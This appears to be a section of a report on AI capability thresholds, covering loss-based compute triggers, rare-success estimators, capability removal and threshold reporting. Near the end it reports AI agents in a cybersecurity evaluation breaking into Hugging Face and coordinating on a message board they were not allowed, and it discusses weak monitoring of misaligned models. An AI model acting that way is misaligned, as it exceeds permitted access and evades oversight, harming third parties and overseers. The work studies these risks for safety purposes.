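The multiplier depends on the reducible loss, so any uncertainty about the floor makes the multiplier uncertain too. The table assumes that the loss falls from 1.97 to 1.95 nats per token and that the compute exponent c is 0.15. It uses the original and corrected floors from the Chinchilla data, along with values two standard errors below and above the corrected floor.

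| Floor (nats) | Reducible loss before | Reducible loss after | Effective compute | Test at 2 times? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.69 (original) | 0.28 | 0.26 | 1.6 times | No |
| 1.76 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 1.9 times | No |
| 1.82 (corrected) | 0.15 | 0.13 | 2.6 times | Yes |
| 1.88 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 5.3 times | Yes |

A developer with a twofold trigger would skip the tests if it used the original floor and run them if it used the corrected one, although the model and its loss are the same. With a fourfold trigger, it would run them only if it used the highest floor.

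Holding the exponent fixed somewhat overstates the difference, because a fit with a higher floor usually has a steeper curve. If a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, the Chinchilla law implies an exponent of c = αβ/(α + β), which is 0.155 for the original fit and 0.178 for the corrected one. With each fit's own exponent, the multipliers are 1.6 and 2.2, so the two fits still lead to opposite conclusions.

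The effect is larger over longer periods. Suppose a developer used loss to measure the scaleup in Anthropic's example, starting from 1.95 nats with an exponent of 0.15, and the loss a year later is 1.887. If the floor is 1.82, effective compute has grown about 81-fold, which matches the doubled rate of progress in the example. If the floor is 1.69, it has grown only 6.3-fold, less than in the example's normal year.

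A developer doesn't need to know the floor if it can read the conversion off an observed curve. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Data Filtering* to measure how much a safety method slowed training. They found the point at which an ordinary training run had the same loss as the model trained with the method, and calculated that the method wasted the equivalent of about 5% of the compute. They didn't have to extrapolate because the ordinary run had already passed through that loss. At the frontier, a new model's loss is usually lower than any the old method has reached, so the developer has to extend the curve, and the conversion depends on the floor again.

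In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss for shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare models by log-perplexity, another name for the loss, and published OpenAI's figures. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics came below 0.8, and at about 0.76 models were solving long-standing open problems.

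Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's test text, which sets the floor for loss, and that small decreases near that floor could bring large gains in ability. With a scaling exponent of 0.15, lowering the loss from 0.80 to 0.76 would take 1.7 times as much compute if the floor were 0.30, and 4.4 times as much if it were 0.60. Setting the limit as a loss avoids having to convert loss to compute. Choosing a safe limit still requires knowing which abilities appear at which loss, and the list above was compiled after the fact.

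### Averages that miss a dangerous domain

Even if the floor is known exactly, average loss on general text barely reflects progress on a rare subject. If one token in 10,000 depends on knowledge of dangerous biology, and the loss on those tokens falls by 1 nat, the average falls by only 0.0001 nats. With a floor of 1.82, less than half a percent more compute would produce the same drop, which is far too small to set off any of the triggers.

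General and domain losses can also move in opposite directions. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, and removed biology articles from the training data for some of them. With the same amount of computation, the filtered models spent more of their training on other subjects, and ended with a lower loss than the unfiltered model on general topics but a higher loss on biology. Someone comparing only the general averages would have judged the filtered models more capable, although they were worse at biology and related subjects such as medicine and chemistry.

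Measuring loss on text from the dangerous domain solves that problem, but this loss can fall for reasons unrelated to dangerous capability. Suppose 10% of the tokens in a set of laboratory protocols are headings, units and stock phrases, and a model trained on more manuals predicts those tokens 0.5 nats better. The domain loss falls by 0.05 nats without any gain in biological knowledge. If the loss started at 1.97, the drop would count as a 3.7-fold increase in compute with a floor of 1.69, or a 15-fold increase with a floor of 1.82. Either would falsely set off an alarm triggered by a twofold increase.

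A sensitive trigger is the better choice when the developer can run the extra tests, because a missed gain can leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, while a false alarm only leads to some unnecessary testing. Measuring the domain loss only on tokens chosen in advance for their technical content would reduce both kinds of error.

### Checking the tokens behind a high loss

A high average loss on dangerous text can also wrongly suggest that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. A model with a loss of 1.5 nats on 95% of biology tokens and 30 nats on the other 5% has an average loss of 2.9 nats. A model with a loss of 2.9 nats on every token has the same average, but the first model predicts most of the text well.

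Shilov and colleagues studied capability removal using Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reserves a small part of the network for a chosen subject, in this case biology. During training, text labeled as biology can change only that part. The researchers then set its parameters to zero, which should remove the model's knowledge of biology and leave the rest intact. At the same loss on general topics, SGTM produced a higher biology loss than data filtering did.

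Deleting part of a network can make it give absurdly low probabilities to relevant words, which raises the loss even if much of the knowledge remains. The researchers corrected for this before interpreting the loss by training a fixed adjustment to the model's score for each vocabulary token.

Then they plotted the loss on every token in the biology test set for SGTM, two kinds of filtering and an unfiltered model. SGTM had moderately raised the loss on many tokens, and there was no large group of extreme values that could have produced the high average by itself. This supports the claim that the model had become worse at biology in general.

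Loss on biology articles doesn't establish that any particular piece of knowledge was gone. The articles are full of ordinary words and names, and a threshold might depend on a few procedures that occupy a tiny share of the tokens. The models were also too small to be tested meaningfully for dangerous knowledge, so Shilov and colleagues had to use loss as a substitute, which they say may not reflect performance on real tasks.

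As a further check, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture containing biology and counted how much biology text it needed to return to the unfiltered model's loss. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens, while a model treated with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training, needed only 13 million. A developer who had measured the RMU model's loss without fine-tuning it could have mistaken suppressed knowledge for missing knowledge.

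### Estimating rare successes

Task-based tests measure dangerous abilities more directly. For example, a developer might count how often the model breaks into a practice computer system. But a model approaching a threshold may succeed very rarely. If it fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, someone who could try 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Correcting for guessing and faulty answer keys doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of attempts.

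Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, proposed two ways to estimate low success rates. The milestone method divides a task into stages and starts the model at each stage in turn, with the earlier ones already completed. The estimated success rate is

P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 after stage 1) × … × P(last stage after all the others).

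Suppose a task has five stages and the model completes each 20% of the time. The product of these rates is 0.032%, or about one success in 3,100 attempts. If the developer runs 500 attempts at the whole task, they have an 85% chance of seeing no success at all. If they instead run 100 attempts at each stage, they can estimate the product with a relative standard error of about 45%, which is imprecise but much more informative than a zero.

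In the expert-guided method, the model proposes several actions at each step and a human expert picks the best one. The researchers then reduce the estimate to account for the expert's help.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods' estimates with actual success rates. Both methods reduced random error but were biased. The milestone method underestimated success on many realistic tasks, and the expert-guided method underestimated it on all of the tasks and by a larger margin.

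The milestone method can underestimate a model's success rate because it assumes that the model follows the planned route. If the model in the example had a 1% chance of finding a shortcut that skips the stages, its true success rate would be about 1.03%, more than 30 times the estimate. The method can also overestimate the rate, since a stage may be easier to complete from a prepared starting point than from the messier state the model would have left.

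Højmark and colleagues attribute the expert-guided method's larger error to the way it lowers its estimate to account for the expert's help. This reduction can be too large because it treats the expert's choice as the only one that could have worked. For example, if the expert chooses among four proposed actions at each of ten steps, and each choice multiplies the estimate by 1/4, the final estimate is about one in a million. But if half of the proposed actions would have worked at each step, the model would have succeeded without help about once in 1,000 attempts.

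Underestimating a model's capability is the dangerous error here, because it makes the model look further from the threshold than it is. Milestones still help identify the stage that holds a model back, as long as nobody treats the product of their success rates as an upper limit on the model's overall success rate.

### How much a model can change between tests

A test measures a model's abilities at one moment, so a developer who relies on the result until the next test has to assume something about how quickly those abilities can change. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities won't make large sudden jumps if inputs such as compute and research effort increase gradually. They allow for fast progress in calendar time, since AI could speed up research.

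The assumption matters because it lets developers learn as they go. A flaw in a safety method that shows up only in stronger models should first appear in a slightly stronger model, where the harm is limited. Developers can also prepare for the next few increases in scale without handling arbitrarily powerful systems. Shah and colleagues concede that if AI jumped in one step from chatbots to systems that could replace all human economic activity, they would very likely have failed to foresee a major problem. They think the history of AI progress makes such a jump unlikely.

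The main objection comes from the experiments with repeated training runs, where narrow skills appeared abruptly and at different times for different seeds. General ability can still improve smoothly, but a threshold may depend on only a few of those skills.

Suppose a dangerous task has five stages. A model completes four of them 90% of the time each and the fifth only 1% of the time, so its overall success rate is 0.7%. If one new skill raises the fifth stage to 90%, the overall rate rises to 59%, even though the model's general ability may hardly have changed. A dangerous task where the model is weak at many stages would be safer in this respect, because several skills would have to improve before the success rate rose much.

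The assumption that capabilities improve gradually is reasonable for planning, but it is weak support for a narrow safety margin. It is more convincing for a broad threshold, such as automating all of a company's research, than for one a model could cross by gaining a single missing skill. Nobody knows how often a dangerous ability would appear in a sudden jump like this, because the evidence of jumps comes mostly from small models.

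### What pretraining loss leaves out

A more basic limitation of every alarm based on pretraining loss is that it misses capabilities gained after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, to teach the model to reason and act. They also give it tools, let it work for longer, and may run many copies as a team. These changes can make a model more capable without lowering its final pretraining loss.

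Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that in OpenAI's published figures, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A trigger based on loss would therefore have missed most of this large improvement. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

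The flat stretch may partly reflect how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz notes that the company changed its tokenizer during this period, possibly without correcting for it, and that the test set was small. He doubts that the curve's shape is an artifact, but these problems would make it hard to apply one limit to several developers.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure progress that pretraining loss doesn't show in models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on web text. If this also held for the leading developers, a cap on pretraining loss would at most halve the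 pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, since a cap would give developers a strong reason to put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

Evaluations of single models can miss abilities that appear when agents work together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, found in its August investigation that about 700 of them had joined the attack after communicating on a message board they weren't supposed to have. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treats the incident and the evidence about Astra as separate signs of growing risk. The underlying model's loss doesn't show how many copies will run or whether they can communicate.

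Developers have begun to watch the later stages of training more closely. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Requiring documentation at this stage covers gains that pretraining loss would miss, but the documentation still needs good measurements of what the model can do.

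### When safety rests on what a model can't do

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows why those measurements matter. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

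METR found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. It also thought, based on unpublished examples, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In its policy, Anthropic expects the case for safety to be simple and to rely heavily on limited capabilities when a risk has only just become plausible, and to need other evidence later. The argument from limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. If the case rests mostly on what a model can't do, underestimating its success rate or testing it too late directly undermines the conclusion, and there may be little other evidence to support it.

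### What a threshold claim should report

A developer who claims a model is below a threshold should give enough detail for others to see what would change that conclusion. The table lists five things to report, with the loss of 1.95 nats as an example where it applies.

| Item | What to report | Why it can change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Floor range | Every plausible floor, with the effective compute that each implies | Floors from 1.69 to 1.88 give multipliers from 1.6 to 5.3 |
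| Token set | The selection rule, the share of tokens kept and the loss on the rest | A fall in domain loss may come from style, and a general average may miss a rare subject |
| Seeds | The number of runs and their spread, or the spread in smaller models if there was only one run | With a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats per run and a floor of 1.82, the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.9 |
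| Margin | The distance to the threshold and the largest change expected before the next test | One new skill could raise a success rate from 0.7% to 59% |
| Elicitation | The tools, prompts, number of attempts and fine-tuning used to bring out the model's best performance | Suppressed knowledge may return after a little fine-tuning |

A model can score low simply because its developer put little effort into elicitation. Anthropic found that some of its early evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated capability was low, and began to track such gaps systematically. Developers should put at least as much effort into elicitation as a capable attacker could, including any tools or teams of agents the attacker could add.

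If the plausible range includes the trigger, the developer should run the full tests. If the tests leave a range that includes the threshold, the accurate report is that the developer cannot rule the ability out, as OpenAI first reported for Astra. The developer can then strengthen its safeguards while it gathers more evidence.
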